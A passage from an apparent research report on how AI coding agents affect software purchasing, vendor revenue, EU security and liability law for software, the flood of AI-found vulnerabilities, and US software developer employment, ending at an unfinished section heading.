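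The questions also cover different events. When an organisation decides not to buy a product, the vendor loses a possible sale, but when it replaces a product, the vendor loses an existing customer. Lucid, for example, looked at commercial products but built its own research tool, Archie, instead of buying one. If most customers behave like Lucid, vendors' growth will slow before their revenue falls.

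### Spending in the national accounts

The US national accounts divide private software investment into packaged software, in-house software, and custom software that firms order from outside developers. Malo and colleagues report the shares for packaged and in-house software.

| Share of US private software investment | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Packaged software | 46.3% | 49.6% |
| Custom software from outside developers | 39.7% | 37.1% |
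| Software made in-house | 14.0% | 13.3% |

The in-house share might not rise even if firms were switching from buying to building on a large scale, because statisticians value in-house software by what firms pay their developers. A developer who earns $150,000 and writes three programs a year adds $150,000 to the total, and would add the same amount if agents helped them write nine. If the firm then needs fewer developers, measured in-house investment falls even though the firm is building more. A program that an HR manager makes with an agent may not count at all.

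The rise in packaged software is better evidence because it reflects what customers pay, and it makes a large shift away from vendors before 2026 unlikely. It is weaker evidence about how many products customers buy, since price rises would also increase the total. The figures stop in 2025, before the release of the agents that do best in the maintenance tests.

Custom software from outside developers lost more share than in-house software did. Firms may have needed fewer contractors because their own staff could do more with agents, or contractors may have charged less. The change could also be unrelated to AI.

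Freelance marketplaces show a similar decline. In its latest reported quarter, Fiverr had 21.9% fewer active buyers than a year earlier, and its marketplace revenue fell 15.5%. Its management partly blamed AI. Upwork lost 4.1% of its active clients. Both sites sell many services besides programming, so this is only weak evidence, but customers may stop hiring people for small jobs before they cancel software subscriptions.

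### Installs of competing products

Some of the most specific data come from Homebrew, a free tool that developers use to install programs on Apple computers. Malo and colleagues used its records to compare commercial products with open-source alternatives. The commercial products included Notion, a workspace for notes and projects, and Postman, which helps programmers test how programs exchange data.

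| Product | Installs in 2019 | Installs in 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Notion | 6,140 | 60,782 |
| AppFlowy, an open-source alternative to Notion | – | about 1,500 |
| Postman | 63,350 | 139,258 |
| Bruno, an open-source alternative to Postman | – | 75,820 |

AppFlowy has barely affected Notion, but Bruno has grown from almost nothing to 54% of Postman's installs. Postman's installs more than doubled over the same period, so Bruno may have attracted more new users than it took from Postman. Postman might still have grown faster without Bruno.

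Bruno's success is also weak evidence about coding agents, because the project began before ChatGPT came out and its users adopted a finished program that other people maintain. It shows that many developers will choose a working free alternative, which they could do before agents existed.

Installs don't measure purchases, because both Postman and Notion can be used for free. Homebrew's figures also cover only Mac users who agreed to share data. These users are mostly technical and should be among the first to replace commercial tools, so the growth in Notion and Postman installs is slight evidence against a rapid shift away from such tools.

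The supply of open source alternatives is growing much faster. The phrase "open source alternative" appeared in the descriptions of 3.3 of every 100,000 new GitHub projects in 2022 and 11.9 in the latest year. Many of these projects may not last. In a small sample, alternatives created since ChatGPT's release had a median of 4 contributors, compared with 167 for older ones, which have had more time to attract people.

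Customers can also stop paying for a product without adopting an alternative. The search found no new open-source alternatives to QuillBot, which sells a tool for rephrasing text, but a customer who already pays for a chatbot can ask it to rephrase a paragraph instead. Neither install counts nor surveys about building software would record that lost sale.

### What large vendors report

On 2 December 2026, Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service, reported quarterly revenue of $11.63 billion, up 13% from a year earlier (Wheatley, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, 2026). Of that, $470 million came from Informatica, a data-management company that Salesforce has bought (Xinhua, *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income*, 2026). Without Informatica, revenue would have grown by roughly 8 to 9%.

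Salesforce expects growth of 8 to 10% next quarter, which disappointed investors. This may not be much of a slowdown, because Salesforce completed its purchase of Informatica in November 2025, so most of next quarter's year-over-year comparison will include Informatica in both years.

Signed contracts are a better guide to future revenue. According to Eastmoney's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13% 上调全年营收指引中值* (2026), Salesforce had $33.6 billion of contracted revenue for the following 12 months, 14% more than a year earlier. Its total contracted revenue, including later years, grew by 10% to $65.3 billion. The part due after 12 months therefore grew by only about 6%.

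Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, told analysts that contracts had become longer across all types of customer and called the company's seats (accounts for individual users) "durable". Longer contracts don't yet show up strongly in the total. Customers who sign them may trust the product, or the vendor may have offered a discount to keep them. Either way, a customer that signs for three years in 2026 has little reason to cancel before 2029, even if it could build a replacement in 2027. Vendors' revenue is therefore slow to reflect what customers would like to do.

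Revenue can also hold steady while a company loses users, if the remaining customers pay more. Lange (2026) reports in *Salesforce's Revenue Grew 13%, but Its Stock Is Down 30% This Year* that about 6% of licences for Salesforce's two main products are for premium editions with more AI features. The company has said that its higher-end editions cost 60 to 80% more. If those customers upgraded from standard licences, the change would have raised the average price by about 4%, enough to offset the loss of roughly one licence in 25.

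ServiceNow, whose software manages IT support and other internal requests, is growing faster. TMTPost's *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌* reports that third-quarter revenue rose 20.5% to $4.1 billion. Contracted revenue for the next 12 months also grew 20.5%, but the company expected that growth to slow to 18.5% in the fourth quarter.

A vendor losing many customers would not normally have 20% more contracted revenue than a year earlier. But Salesforce and ServiceNow are a poor test of whether customers will build what they now buy. People who expect this shift mostly think narrow, simple tools will lose customers first, and these two companies sell large systems connected to much of a customer's other software. Evidence of early losses is more likely to come from companies that sell screen recorders or PDF editors, but many of them are small or privately owned and publish little about their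 customers.

Growth could slow even if customers were not building their own software. In the McKinsey survey, 28% of respondents said their organisation spent over a tenth of its technology budget on AI, which leaves less for other products. Tinkoff and colleagues also found that 14% of respondents at organisations using AI said it had helped reduce the total workforce in the past year, and 39% expected it to do so in the next. Such cuts reduce the income of vendors that charge per user.

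### Changes in how vendors charge

Charging by use would protect a vendor from falling user numbers. If a customer's staff falls from 100 to 80 because AI agents do the rest of the work, a vendor charging $50 a month per user loses $1,000 of its $5,000 monthly revenue from that customer. If the vendor charges for each enquiry handled, it loses nothing as long as the number of enquiries stays the same.

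Large vendors are still early in this change. Salesforce gets about 95% of its revenue from subscriptions and support, and Lange reports that the company charges per user for much of this. In mid-2026, its AI agents and the data service they rely on brought in revenue at an annual rate of nearly $3.9 billion, more than three times the rate a year earlier. That is only about 8% of the revenue Salesforce expects for the full year.

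Salesforce also now offers connections to ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, so a salesperson can update a customer record without opening Salesforce. A Salesforce executive quoted by Wheatley says the customer's existing permissions and procedures still apply. This resembles Fowler's prediction that vendors will keep the official records while customers use different screens. The connections may make Salesforce harder to leave, but they also give customers less reason to pay for a seat for everyone who occasionally needs its records.

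### Software shares in late 2026

Software shares recovered after falling in early 2026, but the recovery has not lasted for some of the largest vendors. ServiceNow's shares fell by 38% in the 14 trading days after its October results, a loss of about $59 billion (Phillips, 2026, *ServiceNow Has Lost About $59 Billion in Value in 14 Trading Days*). Salesforce, Workday and Adobe shares fell too (Moadel, 2026, *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target*). By 4 December, Salesforce's shares were down about 30% for the year.

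Security companies have done far better. Jose reports that shares in CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks more than doubled between the start of 2026 and early October. An index that combines these companies with Salesforce can rise even while investors lose confidence in business applications.

Investors' renewed worries may be more about competition from AI companies than about customers writing their own programs. The Information's *ServiceNow Builds an AI Weapon to Target Salesforce Customers* suggests that one reason for the new slump is Anthropic's expansion into tools for legal, finance, HR and sales work. A customer who switches to one of those tools is still buying software, but from a different vendor.

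Other events have affected the whole technology sector. MarketWatch's *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (2026) mentions the resignation and return of Nvidia's chief executive, doubts about how companies will pay for new data centres, and the prospect of more political scrutiny after the US midterm elections. ServiceNow's profit fell by about 45%, mainly because it earned less interest and had borrowed to buy another company.

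### A firm replacing most of its software

The Hong Kong electronics manufacturer that Forrester describes is one of the few firms reported to be ending many subscriptions at once. Its director is replacing the programs it uses to plan resources, keep staff and customer records, and handle support requests, and plans to replace the online shop next. Most of these are systems of record, which Klotz thinks firms should usually keep buying, so the director has not started with the simplest tools.

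The reported saving of "tens of thousands of dollars a month" is large for a company of 70 people. It means at least $20,000 a month, or about $285 per employee. The saving includes transaction fees as well as subscriptions, so the firm may have been paying far more than one that rents only a few office programs. Firms with smaller bills have less to gain.

The saving also depends on how AI companies charge. The director's system processes about 250 million tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models read and write) a day on three Claude subscriptions and one Codex subscription. If that use were billed by the token, at an illustrative price of $1 per million, it would cost $7,500 a month, more than a third of a $20,000 saving. Forrester doesn't report how much time staff spend checking and fixing the programs.

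If a US firm did the same, most of the evidence in this section would barely change. The firm would count once in the answers to McKinsey's question, the same as a firm that skipped a single PDF tool. The national accounts would show almost no in-house investment, because the firm pays nobody to write code. Its vendors would each lose 70 users, too few to notice in a large company's results.

### What would settle the question

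Each view has implications for what companies buy, and the evidence so far fits some of them better than others.

| View | What it implies for purchases | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers build what they now buy | Vendors of narrow tools lose customers first | Organisations report skipping purchases, but no data show how much vendors have lost |
| The threat of building lowers prices | Renewals get cheaper and few customers cancel | Some buyers bargain harder, but Salesforce is also selling more expensive editions |
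| Vendors provide shared services for custom applications | Vendors charge by use and customers work in their own screens | Some vendors are moving this way, but Salesforce still charges largely per user |
| Upkeep is the main cost | Firms keep buying most software, and some give up programs they built | Spending fits this, but most home-made programs are too new to show whether firms keep them |
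| AI weakens open-source software | Customers eventually have fewer good free alternatives | New alternatives are multiplying, but many have few contributors |

The evidence currently fits the upkeep view best, but the figures would look the same if customers had only just begun to build. Malo and colleagues therefore propose checks for later years. By 2028, more than 18.6% of in-house builders should say they are replacing paid vendors. By 2031, the vendors most exposed to customer building should have more trouble with user numbers, prices, packaging or revenue than less exposed ones.

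The 2028 check is whether the share of in-house builders replacing vendors has risen above 18.6%, and it could mislead in either direction. With more than 13,000 responses, a rise to 20% would be too large to blame on chance in a random sample, but it would mean little for vendors. The share could also fall while replacement grows. If twice as many respondents build in-house next time and 4,000 of them are replacing vendors, the share drops to 15%, although the number replacing vendors has risen by about 60%. Stack Overflow's respondents also choose to take part, so a change in who answers could move the figure. Malo and colleagues want future surveys to separate private tools from tasks that people hand to a chatbot, and to record how much technical help each tool needed.

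For the 2031 check, which compares more and less exposed vendors, revenue alone would be a poor measure because price rises, acquisitions and layoffs at customers also affect it. A better measure would be the number of paid seats per employee among the same customers. If this number fell by a third for screen recorders and stayed the same for payroll systems, that would be good evidence that customers were leaving the more exposed products. Someone would still have to ask them what they use instead, because a switch to a cheaper rival or a general chatbot could produce the same pattern.

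## Who must fix security flaws, and for how long

Software makers owe some maintenance to other people, even when code is cheap to produce. From December 2027, companies that sell software in the European Union will normally have to fix its security flaws for free for at least five years. AI is also finding many more real flaws, so security upkeep may cost more in total even if each repair gets cheaper. A firm that builds a program only for its own use avoids most of the new duties, but no vendor has to repair the program for it.

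A duty to fix security flaws can come from a contract, the rules of a particular industry or general product law. A payroll vendor may promise customers that it will repair serious faults within a day, and carmakers and medical-device makers have their own security rules. Two new EU laws set duties for software in general, and neither makes an exception for code that an AI agent wrote.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

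The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers software and devices that companies supply in the EU and that people can be expected to connect to a network or another device. A phone app, a desktop accounting package and a baby monitor all qualify. Free products can also be covered, for example if the company makes money from users' personal data.

The Act covers SaaS only in part. If a phone app needs the vendor's server to work, the Act covers the server software too. A service that customers use only through a browser generally falls under another EU law, which applies to medium-sized and larger cloud providers. A small company that sells only a browser-based service can therefore fall outside both laws.

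From 11 December 2027, a company that sells a covered product must:

- release it without known exploitable flaws;
- fix flaws "without delay" throughout a support period of at least five years, or for as long as people will use the product if that is shorter;
- provide security updates free of charge, unless a business customer agreed otherwise for custom-made software;
- keep each security update available for at least ten years;
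- tell buyers the month and year in which support ends;
- keep a list of at least the product's direct dependencies.

The support period must be at least five years, and longer for a product that people will use for longer. The duty covers only security, so an invoicing program that adds up a bill wrongly does not break these rules.

Supporting a cheap program may cost more than writing it, since an app written in a weekend can come with five years of security work. The company is allowed to fix only the latest version if customers can move to it without paying for the upgrade or for other changes to their systems. This suits vendors that have agents rewrite their programs often.

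A company that shuts down must warn its users first, but the law cannot make it fix security flaws once it no longer exists. The five-year rule therefore protects customers of one-person vendors less than it appears to.

The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms that the reporting rules already apply. Since 11 September 2026, a company that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send details within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. It must also tell affected users.

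These reporting rules also apply to older products. The other duties will apply to products first sold before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. A security fix or a new menu language would not normally count as a substantial modification, but a new function might. A vendor that uses agents to add features quickly could therefore bring its older products under the full rules sooner.

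Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's dates have not changed since the EU adopted it. In July 2026, the European Commission repeated them in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* and added 67 non-binding practical examples.

### The Product Liability Directive

The second law, the European Union's new Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024), covers compensation for harm. It treats software as a product, including software that customers rent online. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless.

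Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. Property used only for work is excluded, as is work data. A family may have a claim if a photo app destroys its pictures, but a firm has to rely on its contract or other national law if an accounting package corrupts its records.

A missing update can also make a company liable. A product's maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses that defence if the harm came from a faulty update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while it still controlled the product, which includes being able to supply updates. The Directive does not limit this liability to five years, so a vendor that stops releasing updates in year five could still face a claim over harm in year seven. The vendor cannot use its terms and conditions to exclude liability towards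 the injured person.

AI may weaken another defence, which frees a maker from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence will be harder to argue if a widely available AI model can find the flaw in an afternoon. Courts have not yet had a chance to decide this.

The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* made the Directive apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, instead of after 9 December. According to the law blog Product Law Perspective (2026), older products stay under the previous rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones.

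Each EU country also has to write the Directive into its own law, and some are late. The Austrian government had not put its bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Separate liability rules for AI are further off because EU lawmakers disagree about whether to revive them, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

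### The United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no general law that requires software companies to provide security updates for a minimum period. Their duties come mainly from contracts and from rules for particular industries. Since 2023, for example, makers of internet-connected medical devices have had to give the Food and Drug Administration a plan for finding and fixing security flaws. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that mislead customers about security. State law mostly governs product liability, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

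The United Kingdom is somewhere in between. Since April 2024, makers of connected consumer devices have had to state how long they will provide security updates, but they can choose the period. These rules do not cover apps sold on their own. The UK's product liability law was written in 1987 with physical goods in mind, so it is doubtful whether it covers software without a device. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, began reviewing that law in 2025.

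British and American companies must still follow EU rules for products they sell in the EU. Their customers elsewhere will often benefit too, because a vendor that has written a fix for its EU customers has little reason to withhold it from others.

### Four cases

The table shows how the two EU laws treat four people or companies that might use the same code.

| Case | Must fix security flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act | Liable for harm under the Product Liability Directive |
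|---|---|---|
| A vendor sells an AI-written app | Yes | Yes |
| A firm builds a tool only for itself | No | Possibly |
| A volunteer maintains a free open-source package | No | No |
| A company ships the volunteer's package in its product | Yes, for the whole product | Yes, including for harm the package causes |

Using a coding agent does not change a vendor's legal position. Januschewsky, an Austrian communications consultant who builds tools with Claude Code and is about to test a first app for other people, argues that the new liability rules matter more than the EU's AI Act to small firms that build software. That seems right for ordinary programs, because the liability rules apply whether or not a program uses AI.

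The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to a firm that builds a tool only for itself, because the firm does not supply the tool to anyone. The Directive is broader and counts someone who makes a product for their own use as its manufacturer. If a landlord writes a program to control the heating in a block of flats, and a fault lets the pipes freeze and flood a tenant's home, the tenant might have a claim against the landlord. An internal expenses tool is much less likely to cause that kind of harm, but privacy law still requires the firm to protect its employees' personal data.

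A firm that builds its own program instead of buying one saves the cost of complying with the Act, which a vendor would pass on in its price. But it gives up the free security fixes that a buyer of an installed program is entitled to, usually for at least five years.

Neither law applies to a volunteer maintainer who gives software away outside any business. Under the Act, regular releases and financial support from companies do not by themselves make a project commercial, but charging more for technical support than it costs to provide might. A maintainer who sells support to make up for lost rewards could therefore take on a manufacturer's duties, while one who relies on sponsorship probably would not.

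The Act places lighter duties on "open-source software stewards", which are organisations, such as foundations, that provide lasting support for open-source projects meant for commercial use. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited flaws in projects it helps to develop, but it cannot be fined for breaking the rules.

**The company that ships the package** is responsible for flaws in the volunteer's code as well as its own. It must check the package before using it, for example by looking at its history of security updates. If it later finds a flaw, it must tell the maintainer, repair its own product, and share any fix it writes for the package. This could be a lot of work for an app like the Financial Times's, which has more than 2,000 open-source packages.

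The law thus gives companies a new reason to help maintainers. If the maintainer accepts a company's fix, the company can return to the standard version instead of keeping its own altered copy up to date. It might also spend less on a support contract than on learning how the package works. But the Act does not oblige a company to pay the maintainer.

### More flaws than maintainers can fix

These duties come as AI is making flaws much easier to find. The largest published count comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in widely used software. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had flagged an estimated 23,019 flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed 90.6% as real flaws and 62.4% as high or critical.

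By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of repairs for only 97, or 6%, according to the company's count, quoted by the security website Openwall (2026). For high and critical flaws, the figure was 75 out of 530, or 14%, according to an article on longform.social, so maintainers may have repaired the serious ones first. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design repairs.

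In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) finds the low number of repairs odd and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details that outsiders would need to check its claims. Many of the reports may have been only weeks old, which may partly explain the low number. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its model finds serious flaws, but maintainers with no connection to the company describe the same flood of accurate reports.

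Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that at curl, understanding a report and deciding whether it describes a security flaw takes hours to days, and better reports take longer. Fixing the flaw is usually quick, but reports rarely include a fix. Several people often report the same flaw because they ran the same tools.

Stenberg also finds AI much better at spotting bugs than at judging whether they matter for security. This may partly explain why the curl project confirms only about one report in six as a vulnerability, while Anthropic's checkers confirmed nine in ten. The project also receives reports that nobody has checked beforehand.

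Some companies now do more of the checking before they contact maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Even if "thousands" meant only 2,000, the maintainers were spared 95% of the findings.

Public databases show the increase late. Only 88 of the 97 repaired Glasswing flaws had an entry in the CVE list, the main public catalogue of security flaws, or in GitHub's database. The CVE list gained about 48,000 entries in 2025, up from about 40,000 in 2024. It does not consistently record how people found the flaws, so we can't tell from it how much of that growth came from AI.

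### What happens to the yearly bill

Cheaper repairs do not guarantee a smaller bill. Suppose a vendor handles 20 security flaws a year at $4,000 each, which costs $80,000. If AI triples the number of flaws found and halves the cost of handling each one, the vendor pays for 60 flaws at $2,000 each, or $120,000:

*Change in the yearly bill = 3 × ½ = 1.5*

The bill rises by half. To keep it at $80,000, the cost per flaw would have to fall by two thirds.

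A tool that only writes repairs may not even halve the cost. If $3,000 of the $4,000 goes into assessing the report and testing the result, as Stenberg's account suggests it might, free repairs would still leave a bill of $180,000. Agents therefore have to make assessment and testing cheaper too, but these are harder to hand over because agents judge finished work poorly. *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), a podcast, discusses research whose main result, according to the title, is that half of AI-written security repairs don't work.

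The higher bill could be temporary. An old program contains a limited number of flaws, and each repair removes one. If a program has 150 hidden flaws and its vendor repairs 60 a year, they will be gone in two and a half years, provided new code adds none. So far, new code probably does add flaws, since the AI-assisted commits Liu and colleagues studied added more security weaknesses than they removed. A Linux Foundation report likewise finds that AI coding tools add to security debt and to the work of updating components, according to OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026). The bill is more likely to fall if developers use the new flaw-finding models on their own code before releasing it.

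However, waiting is a risky way to save money. The duplicate reports at curl show that several people can find the same flaw independently, and the next person to find it may not report it.

### Do the rules favour large vendors?

Much of the cost of compliance does not depend on how many customers a product has. Suppose the risk assessment, documentation and monitoring of a product cost $30,000 a year. A vendor with 10,000 customers needs $3 a year from each to cover this, and a vendor with 100 customers needs $300. If the product sells for $200 a year, the small vendor's revenue would not cover even these costs. On this reading, the rules protect established companies from the cheaper new competitors that AI coding agents would otherwise make possible.

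But agents can do some of this work. They can draft the documentation, list the components and watch for newly reported flaws. If they cut the cost by 80%, the large vendor would pay $0.60 per customer and the small one $60. The small vendor would still pay a hundred times as much per customer, but the difference would fall from $297 to about $59, and the small vendor could make money at a price of $200.

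The EU has also made some allowances for small companies. They can use simpler documentation, and they face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline. Under the Directive, a manufacturer can agree not to recover compensation from a small company whose software component it uses.

Other costs do not fall with the price of code. Someone has to be available if attackers exploit a flaw at the weekend, and one successful injury claim could ruin a one-person company without insurance. Most vendors can assess their own compliance, but they may need an outside assessor for a password manager or a browser, and always need one for a firewall. Agents should therefore help small vendors most with simple apps that can do little harm, which customers can also most easily build for themselves.

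## What is happening to software developers' jobs

The number of software developers in the United States is still growing slowly, but firms are hiring far fewer young ones. AI probably explains part of the decline since 2024. The earlier decline has other likely causes, including higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. Whether cheaper code will eventually mean fewer developers depends largely on how much more software people want when it costs less, which nobody has measured well.

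### Why productivity can raise or lower employment

Suppose AI lets each developer produce *A* times as much finished software, and competition makes prices fall in line with costs. How much more people buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales when the price falls by 1%. Sales grow by a factor of *A^e*, and each unit takes 1/*A* as much labour, so:

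*Developers needed, compared with before = A^e / A = A^(e − 1)*

| Output per developer | Jobs if *e* = 0.5 | Jobs if *e* = 1 | Jobs if *e* = 1.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% higher | −2% | no change | +2% |
| 30% higher | −12% | no change | +14% |
| Twice as high | −29% | no change | +41% |

At *e* = 1, customers buy more software but spend the same in total, so employment doesn't change. In *AI and Coder Employment*, a Federal Reserve paper, Crane and Soto (2026) think job growth is more likely in the long run, because businesses need time to develop new products that use cheap code.

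The formula somewhat overestimates developer employment, because the price of software also covers sales, support and hosting. If developers' pay is half of a vendor's costs, a 30% rise in their productivity cuts the price by about 12% instead of 23%. Employment then grows only if *e* is above 2.1.

Estimating *e* is hard because software has no natural unit, and firms don't price most of what they build for themselves. Labour studies mostly avoid the problem and instead rank jobs by their exposure to AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) acknowledges that its exposure measures ignore how demand responds to lower prices.

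Review and other human work keep *A* in the formula well below the growth in code. The flat use of new apps suggests that *e* is low for consumer software, though it could be higher for firms that have always wanted more internal tools than they could afford. But if office staff at those firms build the tools with agents, demand for software can grow without creating jobs for developers.

### Employment, pay and job postings

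| United States | Earlier | Latest | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software developers employed | 1,654,440 (May 2024) | 1,687,890 (May 2025) | +2% |
| Developers' median pay | $133,080 (May 2024) | $135,980 (May 2025) | +2% |
| All staff at software publishers | 664,300 (November 2022) | 652,900 (August 2026) | −2% |
| Index of developer postings on Indeed | 233.9 (February 2022) | 78.3 (October 2026) | −67% |

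The first two rows come from the government's wage survey, as copied by bls-wages.pages.dev's *Software Developers salary* and officeblues.pages.dev. The other two come from Malo and colleagues. The third row is only a rough guide, because software publishers employ many people who aren't developers and most developers work elsewhere.

The official forecast for job growth has fallen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* projects that jobs in these occupations will grow 10% between 2025 and 2035. The previous projections, listed in O*NET's *National Employment Trends*, add up to 15% growth between 2024 and 2034.

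Job postings measure hiring, so they can fall sharply while employment holds steady. Suppose a firm has 100 developers, loses 20 a year and wants to grow by five, so it advertises 25 jobs. If only eight leave the next year and the firm wants to grow by one, it advertises nine. Postings have fallen by 64%, but the firm is still growing. Something similar seems to have happened across the US economy. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of payroll records, finds that both hiring and departures have fallen since 2022.

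Almost 60% of the fall in developer postings came before ChatGPT's release, by which time the index had fallen to 142.5. Postings have risen 16% since January 2025. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, senior roles account for 71% of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title account for 37%, with some postings in both groups. Part of the increase may not lead to jobs, because AI makes it easier for firms to advertise posts they have little intention of filling.

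Crane and Soto looked at employment directly, using a monthly government survey of households. To help distinguish lower demand for coders from a bad period for the industries that employ them, they calculated how the number of coders would have changed if coders had remained a constant share of each industry's workforce. After this adjustment, employment of coders has grown about 3% a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than before. Over three years, that would leave about 9% fewer coders than the earlier trend implied. The method can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that reduced demand for coders at the same time.

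Freelancers may be doing worse. Upwork has lost clients, and the value of the work it handled in its latest reported quarter was 3.6% lower than a year earlier. Research by Demirci and colleagues, cited by Malo and colleagues, found that demand for freelance work that is easy to automate had weakened relative to demand for work requiring manual skills. But Fiverr's remaining buyers are spending more each, and Upwork reports growth in AI-related work.

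### Young developers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, a payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They followed the same firms throughout and sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group is 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three fifths (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap.

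The 19% figure covers accountants, receptionists and many other workers as well as developers. In slides from January 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that the number of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 20% since late 2022. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates these figures every month, and its October release still showed a large decline for the youngest developers, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth for the rest.

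Employment of young developers weakened because firms hired fewer of them, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Their base pay has changed little compared with other workers'. For a while, their pay rose somewhat faster than older developers', perhaps because firms cut back most on hiring lower-paid engineers.

AI could affect young workers more because they rely on knowledge from courses and textbooks, which language models have also learned, while experienced workers have more knowledge that nobody has written down. The declines are also largest in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI instead of working through them with it. Both patterns are consistent with AI causing the declines, but they don't prove it.

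Other results from the same study weaken that explanation. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks from 18 to 9 percentage points after accounting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. Part of the gap may therefore reflect something else that hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, although AI may simply be best at graduates' work. In a large government survey, the gap by 2024 was 2 points, compared with 13 in the payroll data, and was within the survey's margin of error. ADP also has few very small firms as customers, so its payroll figures may miss young people who join start-ups.

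### Other countries

Denmark has the same age pattern as the United States, according to work by Humlum and Vestergaard that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarises. But employment changed no differently at Danish firms that encouraged staff to use AI than at firms that didn't. If AI were replacing junior staff, junior employment should have fallen more at the firms that encouraged its use. In the United States, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment did fall sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not, while senior employment barely changed. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so other differences between them could explain either result.

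*What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, cites British research that found less hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI. Software's share of job postings has been rising in most of the large economies that Indeed Hiring Lab tracks, but not in Germany or France.

### Interest rates, the pandemic, tax and offshoring

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates discourage firms from paying developers now for products that will earn money years later. SIEPR cites two papers that found hiring in AI-exposed occupations started to fall after rates began to rise but before ChatGPT came out.

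Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that accounting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes their estimate. Their sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss much of the effect on software. Still, interest rates don't explain the most recent losses well, because the gap for young workers kept widening long after rates peaked.

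The pandemic hiring boom explains another part of the decline. In February 2022, Indeed had more than twice as many developer postings as before the pandemic, so a return to the earlier level would have cut them by more than half. Among young workers in the payroll data, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed up to mid-2020, and has since fallen 30 points relative to them. Roughly 13 of those 30 points reversed the boom, and the other 17 were a further relative decline.

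A US tax change also made developers more expensive. From 2022, firms had to spread the deduction for domestic software development over five years. For example, a start-up with $1 million in revenue and $1 million in developers' pay made no profit, but it could deduct only $100,000 of that pay in the first year. It therefore owed $189,000 in tax, which is 21% of the other $900,000. Congress restored the immediate deduction in July 2025. Developer job postings had already begun to recover by then, though the restored deduction may have helped.

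Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue against the tax explanation because their results barely change when they leave out computer occupations, and change only slightly when they leave out technology firms. Tax is therefore a poor explanation for the lost jobs of young receptionists and accountants, but these results don't show how much the tax change reduced hiring of young developers.

Their evidence on offshoring has the same limitation. Young workers also lost ground in exposed jobs that people can't do remotely, so offshoring can't explain the whole pattern. But developers can easily work remotely, and a firm that sends its simpler programming abroad would need fewer juniors at home. The tax rules probably discouraged this, because firms had to spread the deduction for foreign development over 15 years.

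Any general slowdown in hiring hurts young people most, because they don't yet have a job to keep. The growth in older developers' employment therefore doesn't rule out interest rates or tax as causes. But young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI has also fallen relative to that of people the same age in less exposed jobs, which a general slowdown would not explain so easily.

The timing suggests that AI played a larger role in later years. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that, under its broadest set of controls, the declines in exposed occupations became statistically significant only in 2024, and it thinks other factors probably caused the earlier declines. By 2024, AI models were much better and more firms were using them. Companies' statements blaming layoffs on AI are weaker evidence, because those companies may be correcting earlier over-hiring or freeing up money to invest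 in AI. Human resources executives told researchers that AI's effects were clearer in decisions not to hire.

### From writing code to checking it

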